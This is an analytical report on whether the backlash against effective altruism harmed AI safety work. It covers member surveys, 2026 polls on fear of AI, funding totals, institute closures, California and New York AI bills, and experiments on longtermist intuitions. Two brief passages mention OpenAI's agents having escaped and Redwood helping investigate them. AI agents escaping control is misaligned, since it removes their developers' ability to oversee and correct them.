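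A smaller survey of 398 people ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse, yet respondents thought they had become more satisfied since late 2022. Those who had answered both surveys had scored the community at 7.4 in 2022 but now recalled a score of 6.9. They may have been thinking of the following weeks, when the worst details came out, or they may have misremembered. If they misremembered, the earlier comparison may be unreliable too, because its "before" score also relied on memory. However, that comparison has independent support, because the 2022 survey opened before the crisis and scores fell as the crisis unfolded.

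By then FTX was one grievance among several. Of the 304 members who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 22% rated the choice of causes as very important, 20% leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals and 16% too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. Another 13% cited FTX specifically, and 4% the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman, though members could give more than one reason. The complaint about AI resembles Davis's in Jacobin, but people inside the movement made it almost three years earlier.

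In the same survey, 41% agreed that the movement had a vacuum of leadership and 22% disagreed. Thirty-one per cent had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Only 4% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. People who had quit altogether were unlikely to fill in the questionnaire, so the true figures must be higher. Still, most of those who remained seem to have treated the name as the problem, which would be sensible if the hostility was to the movement's reputation and not to what it did.

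### The latest figures and who the members are

The most recent large survey of members ran at the end of 2024. David Moss of Rethink Priorities wrote under *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) that he planned to keep it open until 31 December. Satisfaction averaged 7.11, close to 7.16 in the full 2022 survey and 7.26 in 2020. About 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years. Just over half rated their comfort with telling others about their involvement above the midpoint of the scale.

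It would be generous to call this a full recovery. The 398 people surveyed the previous winter were recruited through narrower channels, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Newer members are also happier, with those who joined in 2024 averaging 7.55 and those who joined before 2010 averaging 6.25. The overall average can therefore hold steady while unhappy members leave and newcomers replace them. The number of respondents also fell, from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. Weaker publicity for the survey may explain part of that drop, but people leaving the movement would also produce one.

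In the same survey, about 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white. The average age was 32, up from 27 in 2014. Almost 30% of those who had been to university had attended one of the world's top 25. Politically, 70% were on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre, 7% libertarian and 4.5% on the right. A quarter were vegan and another fifth vegetarian. There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can check how representative these respondents are, and the less committed are probably missing from the sample.

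These figures support some of the critics' factual claims. Cremer and Kemp were right that the movement doesn't resemble the public it hopes to protect. Republicans who regard effective altruists as political opponents are mostly right about how effective altruists vote, though the share on the centre-left has been growing while the share further left has shrunk. Earning to give became more popular despite FTX's collapse. In 2024, 15% called it their main career strategy, up from 10% in 2022. Members were older by then and more of them had jobs, which probably explains some of the increase.

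### Fear of AI in the autumn of 2026

Many more people have an opinion about AI than about effective altruism, and the two opinions are separate matters. Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the figure that most outlets repeated, and *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russia's state news agency Sputnik, gives the detailed results. In the poll, 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and 46% called the risk large or moderate, which together make the 63%. Another 15% thought the risk was small, 7% denied it, and the rest didn't know.

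The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates these answers. A person who calls a risk "moderate" may not worry much about it, and pollsters can't tell whether that person means 1% or 40%. The policy questions are easier to interpret. Forty-eight per cent agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted it to continue. Forty-three per cent would rather let America fall behind other countries than take risks to stay ahead, and 37% preferred the opposite.

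Other pollsters got compatible results over the next few weeks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted to keep it under human control. Respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it.

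Most Americans agreed with AI safety researchers about the pace of development during the same weeks when the administration was calling the danger a hoax, but the polls can't show that the attacks backfired. The escape of OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown had all made news before the poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented the Politico poll as coming after warnings from industry figures, which are at least as good an explanation for the result. Public First was already interviewing people on the day Trump posted his messages. Without August results for the same question, it isn't certain that 63% was an increase.

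Over a longer period, concern did split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61% and 44%. Events may have frightened everybody, with Republican hostility to "doomers" cancelling the effect among conservatives. Or liberals may have come to distrust AI because its owners had befriended Trump. Both explanations fit the figures, but they have opposite implications for whether the campaign harmed AI safety. Concern among conservatives did not collapse, since 44% were still worried in 2026.

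People's reasons for fearing AI also bear on Sacks's theory that a network of donors manufactured the fear. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News found that they were worried about jobs. Effective altruists have spent most of their AI money on work to prevent loss of control. If their advocacy had created the public's distrust, one would expect loss of control to be the public's main worry.

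### What the polls missed

Singer wrote in October that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He cited The Economist's article of 1 October, "How effective altruism conquered the world", but gave no percentage, sample size or question, so the claim is hard to interpret. It is consistent with Pulse, where about two-thirds of those who really knew the movement liked it, but also with YouGov's 81% from 2023, most of which came from people who almost certainly didn't know what they were approving. Majority support among the respondents means little unless they had to show that they were familiar with effective altruism.

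No pollster appears to have published a measure of awareness since the attacks of September 2026. The 1–2% figure dates from the spring of 2025 and may now be badly out of date, because a cabinet department has since denounced effective altruism by name and The Economist has put it on its cover. Many more people have probably seen the phrase, and some will have first met it as an insult. Repeating Pulse with the same checks would show whether the September campaign made the movement better known, more disliked or both.

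Surveys of influential people are scarcer still. The researchers polled some educated and well-informed Americans in February and March 2023, after FTX collapsed. In surveys from that period, people who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement about one and a half standard deviations lower than people who knew only of the movement. This would put the average member of the first group below roughly 93% of the second, but the estimate was very uncertain because so few people knew of both. A reader of the researchers' post asked about machine-learning researchers, the technology scene around San Francisco and academics at leading universities, and learned that nobody planned to survey them. The researchers had also heard that FTX had especially alarmed people who work in policy. They thought this plausible but suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much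 outsiders care.

Even when surveys reach the right people, they tend to reach very few of them. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents from a meeting of the movement's leaders, and a shorter version for other organisations had seven. It covered hiring and funding rather than hostility, but a survey of attitudes would face the same difficulty. With 25 respondents, each person accounts for four percentage points, and one absent funder may matter more than everyone present. National polls reach many more people but can miss small, influential groups. A random sample of 5,600 adults would probably include no congressional staffers, so Pulse would not have detected it if the attacks had turned every adviser on the relevant committees against AI safety researchers.

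## What the records show about harm to AI safety work

Records of decisions about grants, university posts and laws show what happened to AI safety work after 2021 more clearly than they show why it happened.

AI safety groups lost money when FTX collapsed because the donor was a fraudster and went bankrupt. They would have lost it even if everybody had admired effective altruism, so that loss was harm from the fraud. The backlash did harm only where a donor, official or recruit held back, or did something damaging, out of hostility to the movement or fear of being linked to it.

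### What the Future Fund gave and what FTX's estate took back

At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates from the fund's grants database that about $32 million, roughly a fifth of all its grants, went to AI safety between February and August. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a similar total of $30 million, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

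The $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic was an investment, so Anthropic kept the cash and FTX's bankruptcy estate kept the shares. The estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers.

Grants had no such protection, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some of the payments a company made before it failed. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. That total covers charities of every kind. It probably includes the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures repaid, which would leave about $43 million from the others.

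Some of the demands went to AI safety groups. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reports that the estate was exploring whether it could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. The estate also demanded $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue in a former hotel in Berkeley. Protos' headline, *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, shows how press coverage could combine the fraud and the backlash, though the estate wanted its money back regardless of who had spoken there.

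Many people with grants under $50,000 also received letters asking for the money back. Such a letter was frightening for someone who had already lived on the grant for a year, even if the FTX estate never sued. The deadline for suing has passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though people with large grants outside the United States may still face some risk.

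AI safety groups probably lost more from grants that the fund never made. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that funding across all the fund's causes was several hundred million dollars a year lower than people had expected a year earlier. If AI safety had kept its one-fifth share, it would have received $60 million of every $300 million lost. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. So AI safety may have lost more in expected funding than Open Philanthropy was giving it. But those expectations depended on a fortune that was smaller and less secure than it looked.

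### How other funders responded

Within days of FTX's collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments for about a month, while honouring existing ones and still considering urgent requests. It would then raise its standard for funding, because the Future Fund's grantees would now be applying to it too. Karnofsky said it would have had to do so anyway, because its capital had fallen that year, partly due to the drop in Meta's shares, and the number of longtermist projects was growing. None of these reasons involves hostility to effective altruism or longtermism.

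Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people whose Future Fund money had never arrived, or who wanted to set theirs aside for FTX's creditors. It records $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans, and lists its grants to organisations separately. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, which was more than half of its spending on the field since 2019 and nearly as much as the Future Fund had paid out. So within about a year the field as a whole had replaced the money it actually lost, but the new money didn't necessarily reach the people who had lost their grants.

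Hostility may have influenced a later decision. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also stopped planning to enter new causes in the near term. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone, attributes this to Dustin Moskovitz becoming more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be both good and *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions.

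If Habryka is right, the backlash directly harmed AI safety work. A useful project could lose its funding because a journalist might make it look bad, and the funder's staff might stop proposing such projects. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided", and Habryka is a disappointed grantee as well as a witness. But his dates are plausible, because they follow FTX's collapse, and the later ones also follow the fight over OpenAI's board. One reader commented under *An update from Good Ventures* that Moskovitz still gave more to the reader's favourite causes than anyone else in the world.

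### AI safety funding since then

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. It committed more than twice as much in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The 2026 grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. These totals aren't directly comparable with the $46 million estimate for 2023, which covers a narrower set of grants.

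Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) brings the main funders together.

| Funder | AI safety money in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
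| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

By this count, funding will have roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, so the field depends a little less on one couple's fortune.

Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. Some money appears twice, because one funder passes it to another. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview, not $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them. Even if the foundation gives nothing and Longview gives only what it gave in 2025, the total will have more than doubled.

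Coefficient Giving says it has grown because of evidence that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money. Neither reason suggests that hostility to effective altruism has made Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, retreat from the field.

Some funders have also adopted rules that address critics' complaints about conflicts of interest. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving said its shares in the for-profit AI companies it invests in would by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Such rules can make AI safety research more credible, so if critics prompted them, that part of the backlash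 helped the field somewhat.

Funders still watch their reputations. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It also says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A funder might make the same choices without any campaign against effective altruism, but one that was nervous about the campaign would probably be stricter.

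### The money tied up in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could make all these sums look small. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its employees have pledged shares that the company will match, up to three for one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values all these shares together at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The same calculation gave $156 billion four days earlier. Each one-dollar fall in the share price lowers the total by about $1.6 billion.

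The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding.

If 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.4 billion, about three-quarters of everything Manifund expects it to get in 2026. But nobody has announced such an allocation, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait longer. Causes with no connection to effective altruism will also compete for the money. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, the government's savings programme for children.

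The new donors could still avoid charities with a controversial name. Pollard sees little sign of that and writes that effective altruist ideas are "rebounding" in the technology circles that expect to become rich. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Donations funded by Anthropic shares will test whether they have. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how investors value those companies. OpenAI has already brought in Redwood, which depends on philanthropic grants, to help investigate its escaped agents.

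### Two institutes at Oxford

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. Nick Bostrom had founded it, Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* there, and its staff produced much of the early research on the dangers of advanced AI. Critics could easily present the closure as Oxford disowning longtermism.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze began before Torres's first essays against longtermism, the collapse of FTX and the release of Bostrom's old email. It would eventually have forced the institute to close even without the backlash.

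The final decision did come in a bad year for Bostrom. His email had become public that January, and the university had investigated it. Oxford might have tried harder to keep the institute if its director had been less of an embarrassment, but this is speculation, and the faculty had already been restricting the institute for three years.

AI safety lost less than the institute's fame suggests. The institute's best-known policy group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent in 2021 and continued working.

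The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. Hilary Greaves was its first director, and it published "The Case for Strong Longtermism" as a working paper. Its closure is a clearer loss to longtermism than to AI safety, because its philosophers and economists worked mostly on how to compare causes. The hostility might have contributed, but so might ordinary factors such as money, staff departures and the same faculty's dislike of semi-independent institutes. The public record contains nothing comparable to the 2020 freeze that would help separate these factors, so it would be wrong to count this closure as damage from the backlash.

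### Names people have stopped using

Open Philanthropy says it changed its name because it now works with more donors. This is believable, because an adviser to many rich families has good reason to drop a name that people associate with one couple. The old name didn't contain the words "effective altruism" anyway. A new name might also make the organisation harder to attack, but it gave little protection, as shown by the memo that circulated in the White House ten months later.

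Smaller groups have had more trouble. An organiser at EA Netherlands said that friendly organisations had explicitly told the group they didn't want to be publicly associated with it, because its name put off people whose support they needed. The organiser thought the problem was worst in the United States. This is good evidence of reputational harm, since the organisations that refused liked the group's work. But it comes from one organiser, who didn't name the organisations, so it can't show how widespread such refusals are.

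Anthropic's leaders have gone beyond staying silent about effective altruism. Curi and Caputo report that the company has been working to distance itself from the movement, and that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell made their denials in 2025, before the Pentagon dispute, but Trump's political adviser still used the family ties against the company. A company may hurt its reputation more with a denial that looks evasive given the evidence than with a short explanation of which ideas it accepts.

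The word "longtermism" is disappearing from fund names too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individual researchers, spent about $4.3 million on AI safety in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025. In August 2026, it announced that it would close. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million will start a new fund for AI safety.

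Many individuals have made the same change. By the winter after Bankman-Fried's trial, far more members had dropped the name "effective altruism" than had stopped working on the movement's projects. Local groups have taken neutral names, and some university groups now offer only AI safety programmes. Embarrassment about FTX probably explains much of this, but AI safety has also grown large enough to recruit people who were never interested in the movement's global health work. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI because it thought powerful AI might arrive soon, a reason it would have had even without the FTX fraud.

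The change of name doesn't alter the work of a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, and it may make it easier to get a meeting with a Republican senator. But some effective altruists worry about new recruits, because they have met people who completed an AI safety course and didn't seem to know that anyone feared human extinction. They also fear that organisations will gradually give up their original purpose to gain influence. Hiding the movement's ideas would then harm AI safety, but slowly and in ways that grant totals don't measure.

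### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

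The bill had a real connection to effective altruism. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Open Philanthropy had given the center millions of dollars. Investors and founders who disliked the bill described it as the work of effective altruists and doomers, and some accused its backers of inventing a danger to control an industry. The online magazine Pirate Wires accused Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services. He gave up his shares. Opponents had treated Hendrycks as a representative of effective altruism, but he is one of the movement's harshest critics, and two years later he published his essay against utilitarians at AI companies.

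Both houses passed the bill in August by comfortable majorities, despite months of attacks linking it to effective altruism. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, which didn't mention effective altruism, he objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, although a small model might be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. He said this approach could give the public a false sense of security.

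Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not be his real ones, but there are strong explanations other than the backlash. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have cost them money and exposed them to lawsuits. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it too, and Newsom had publicly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill favoured hypothetical existential risks over present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her complaint matches the AI ethicists' objection, and it is the best sign that the intellectual critique reached someone with influence over the outcome. Still, if effective altruism had never existed, these companies would have fought the same bill, and Newsom would probably have vetoed it.

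### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's AI safety bills, SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise safety concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or a shutdown switch, or make developers liable for a disaster itself. Experts appointed by Newsom had recommended much of the approach, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

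Effective altruism did not become more respectable in those 12 months, and David Sacks was now making his complaints about it from the White House. If the effective altruist label had defeated SB 1047, it should have hurt SB 53 too. The more obvious difference between the bills is what they required of companies. The attacks might have persuaded Wiener to make SB 53 less demanding, but the veto alone gave him enough reason to do that.

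New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul agreed to sign only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. She signed it about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

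Supporters of AI safety got two laws in the states where most leading American AI companies work. Both laws are weaker than the original proposals, mostly because of ordinary lobbying by companies that expected to pay for compliance. The industry had reason to oppose liability regardless of its views on effective altruism.

### Renamed institutes and federal policy

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change moved the institute away from what AI ethicists study but kept much of what worries effective altruists. The institute has since set up the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers, according to Manifund, include Anthropic, OpenAI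 and Microsoft. "Safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, and Britain wanted good relations with the new administration and investment from American companies. This explains the new name better than British criticism of longtermism does.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that made developers report their safety tests on the most powerful models. Vice President Vance then told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that emphasized support for the industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was still to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

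A Republican president who had promised to cut regulation and beat China would have done most of this even without Sacks's dislike of effective altruists. But Sacks was his adviser on AI, and an adviser who regarded AI safety groups as honest specialists might have kept more of the Biden order. The backlash is therefore modestly to blame here, more so than in Britain.

The attacks of September 2026 are too recent for the record to show their effect. The two AI safety bills in the House dated from July, and the administration had opposed state regulation for more than a year. Curi and Caputo wrote in September that concern about AI safety had become bipartisan. Officials can refuse meetings or drop an expert from a list without leaving a public trace, so such damage may already exist.

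Supporters of regulation are still active in Washington. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there. Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, according to Canelakes. Their spending may help pass a law, but it also gives critics like Sacks more grants to cite.

### Why growth doesn't rule out harm

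The harm done by the backlash is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose donors would have given AI safety $2.1 billion in 2026 if nobody had attacked effective altruism. If they give the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects, the backlash will have reduced donations by $250 million, even though the total will be more than three times the figure for 2025. Nobody can observe how much donors would have given without the backlash. Rapid progress in AI has both frightened and enriched donors, and this could have raised donations enough to hide a large loss.

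The timing of a loss matters too. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that money received today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. By that reasoning, if a researcher left the field in early 2023 for lack of a $50,000 grant, the field lost more than the sum suggests, and a $160 million grant in 2026 can't replace the missed years of work. Funding totals also don't show which projects a nervous funder turned down.

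These points show that hidden harm is possible, but a claim that it is large still needs evidence, such as donors who say they gave less or officials who say they stopped listening. The best evidence of this kind so far comes from Habryka and the Dutch organiser, who both describe limited damage.

The last column of this table contains judgements rather than measurements. It covers only hostility to effective altruism and longtermism, and leaves out the direct effects of the fraud.

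| Outcome | Figure | Main rival cause | Likely share due to the backlash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future Fund grants ended or reclaimed | About $32 million to AI safety by August 2022; $70 million reclaimed from charities of all kinds | Fraud and bankruptcy | Almost none |
| Expected FTX money that never came | Several hundred million dollars a year, all causes | Fraud and bankruptcy | Almost none |
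| Open Philanthropy's pause in 2022 | Planned for about a month | More applicants and less capital | Almost none |
| Good Ventures leaves some sub-causes | Under 5% of its annual grantmaking | Limits on how fast it could expand | Perhaps half, if Habryka is right |
| Future of Humanity Institute closes | After 19 years | Dispute with its faculty from 2020 | Under a tenth |
| Global Priorities Institute closes | One institute, 2025 | Money, staffing or university politics | Unknown |
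| Open Philanthropy takes a new name | One funder | Work with more donors | Small |
| Members drop the name "effective altruism" | 31% of those surveyed in 2023–24 | AI safety becomes a field of its own | More than half |
| Veto of SB 1047 | One bill | Industry lobbying and the bill's scope | About a tenth |
| SB 53 and RAISE weaker than first proposed | Two laws | Industry lobbying and the earlier veto | About a tenth |
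| British institute renamed | One institute | Security priorities and relations with Washington | Under a tenth |
| American institute renamed, Biden order revoked | One institute, one order | A new president opposed to regulation | A tenth to a quarter |
| Federal policy since September 2026 | No usable measure yet | Rivalry with China and fear for the stock market | Too early to judge |

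## Experiments on how people react to these values

Experiments can test whether the ideas themselves put people off. Grant totals and vetoes don't isolate that effect, because the people who made those decisions had also heard about FTX, the donors and the politics. Researchers can present an idea without that history, randomly vary one detail between participants, and see whether the answers change. Few Americans knew the term "effective altruism", so most participants probably had no view of the movement. They could still dislike the goal, distrust a person who calculates how to reach it, or dislike the name.

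### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought that going from near-extinction to extinction was a bigger loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction, even though it adds fewer deaths, because it also destroys the whole future. Longtermists usually agree with him.

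Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this comparison to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. In the middle case, 80% of people died. The researchers randomly varied the text. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, they reminded participants about long-term consequences. In a fourth, they told participants that, unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. They also tested 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, who considered existential risk the most important cause.

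| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages include only participants who ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, which excludes a third of the students who read the plain version.

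Most people don't start with the longtermist judgement, but many reach it after reading a few sentences. The promise of a wonderful future attracted people, which is evidence against the idea that such visions are repellent in themselves. But the future in the text contains only ordinary, happy humans, with no digital minds, posthumans or colonised galaxies, so the experiment doesn't test the parts that Torres objects to. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, especially in the version that told them in bold type to remember the long term.

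People can also support preventing extinction without finding it *uniquely* bad. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called extinction bad. The participants rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Sixth out of eight

People may want to prevent extinction without sharing strong longtermists' view that it should come first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But when the researchers asked 185 other Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments. People apparently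 give serious issues higher priority when they consider them alone than when they compare them with others.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would put preventing extinction first from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to divide resources between extinction and five everyday issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

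In the other experiment, with 568 people, half took a 10-to-15-minute course on multiplying an event's probability by its stakes, the reasoning behind Greaves and MacAskill's table of what $100 can buy. Most learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three exercises right. The course made almost no difference to their priorities (−0.69 with the course and −0.68 without), but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

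The untrained groups in these two experiments scored 0.54 and −0.68 on nearly the same question. That gap of 1.2 points is far larger than the effect of either lesson, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the sample or on how the earlier questions led up to this one. People in both experiments learned expected-value reasoning and kept much the same views, and neither experiment shows them rejecting it. The 185 Americans wanted to spend far more on extinction risks than they thought the world spends now (a median of 11% of global income, compared with 2%).

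### Creating happy people

*Astronomical Waste* relies on counting people who might never exist. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked the public about such cases in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create an unhappy one, so they didn't hold the "person-affecting" view that adding happy people is morally neutral.

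Participants were less consistent about whole populations. They preferred both a higher total and a higher average of happiness, and their preference for a higher average sometimes led them to strange conclusions. For example, they approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone already there. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they gave more weight to the total, as a utilitarian would.

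When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, just above the midpoint of 4. This supports one premise of the longtermist argument, though perhaps not by much. In a small pilot for the population experiments, the median participant would create a world with 10 suffering people only if it also had at least 1,000 happy ones. People can also think one more happy life is good without accepting that trillions of such lives would outweigh everyone now alive.

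### Would you trust someone who would push?

People may accept a goal but still distrust those who pursue it by calculation. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five workers from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Participants learned how another person had answered, then judged that person.

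In the first experiment, 195 Americans rated people who refused to push as much more moral and trustworthy than people who would push. The average ratings were about 1.1 standard deviations apart (*d* ≈ 1.1). Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference was smaller when money was involved. In a trust game, a participant may send part of a sum to a partner, the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. The 144 people who played for real money sent 59% to a partner who refused to push and 40% to one who would push (*d* = 0.46).

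The distrust depended on how the person was killed. When the stranger fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, participants still trusted the calculating partner less. But when someone only had to switch the trolley to a track with one worker on it, the difference in trust disappeared, and in the largest experiment (740 people) 64% preferred the partner who would switch. Since both choices sacrifice one person for five, participants seem to have objected to using a person as a tool rather than to counting lives in general.

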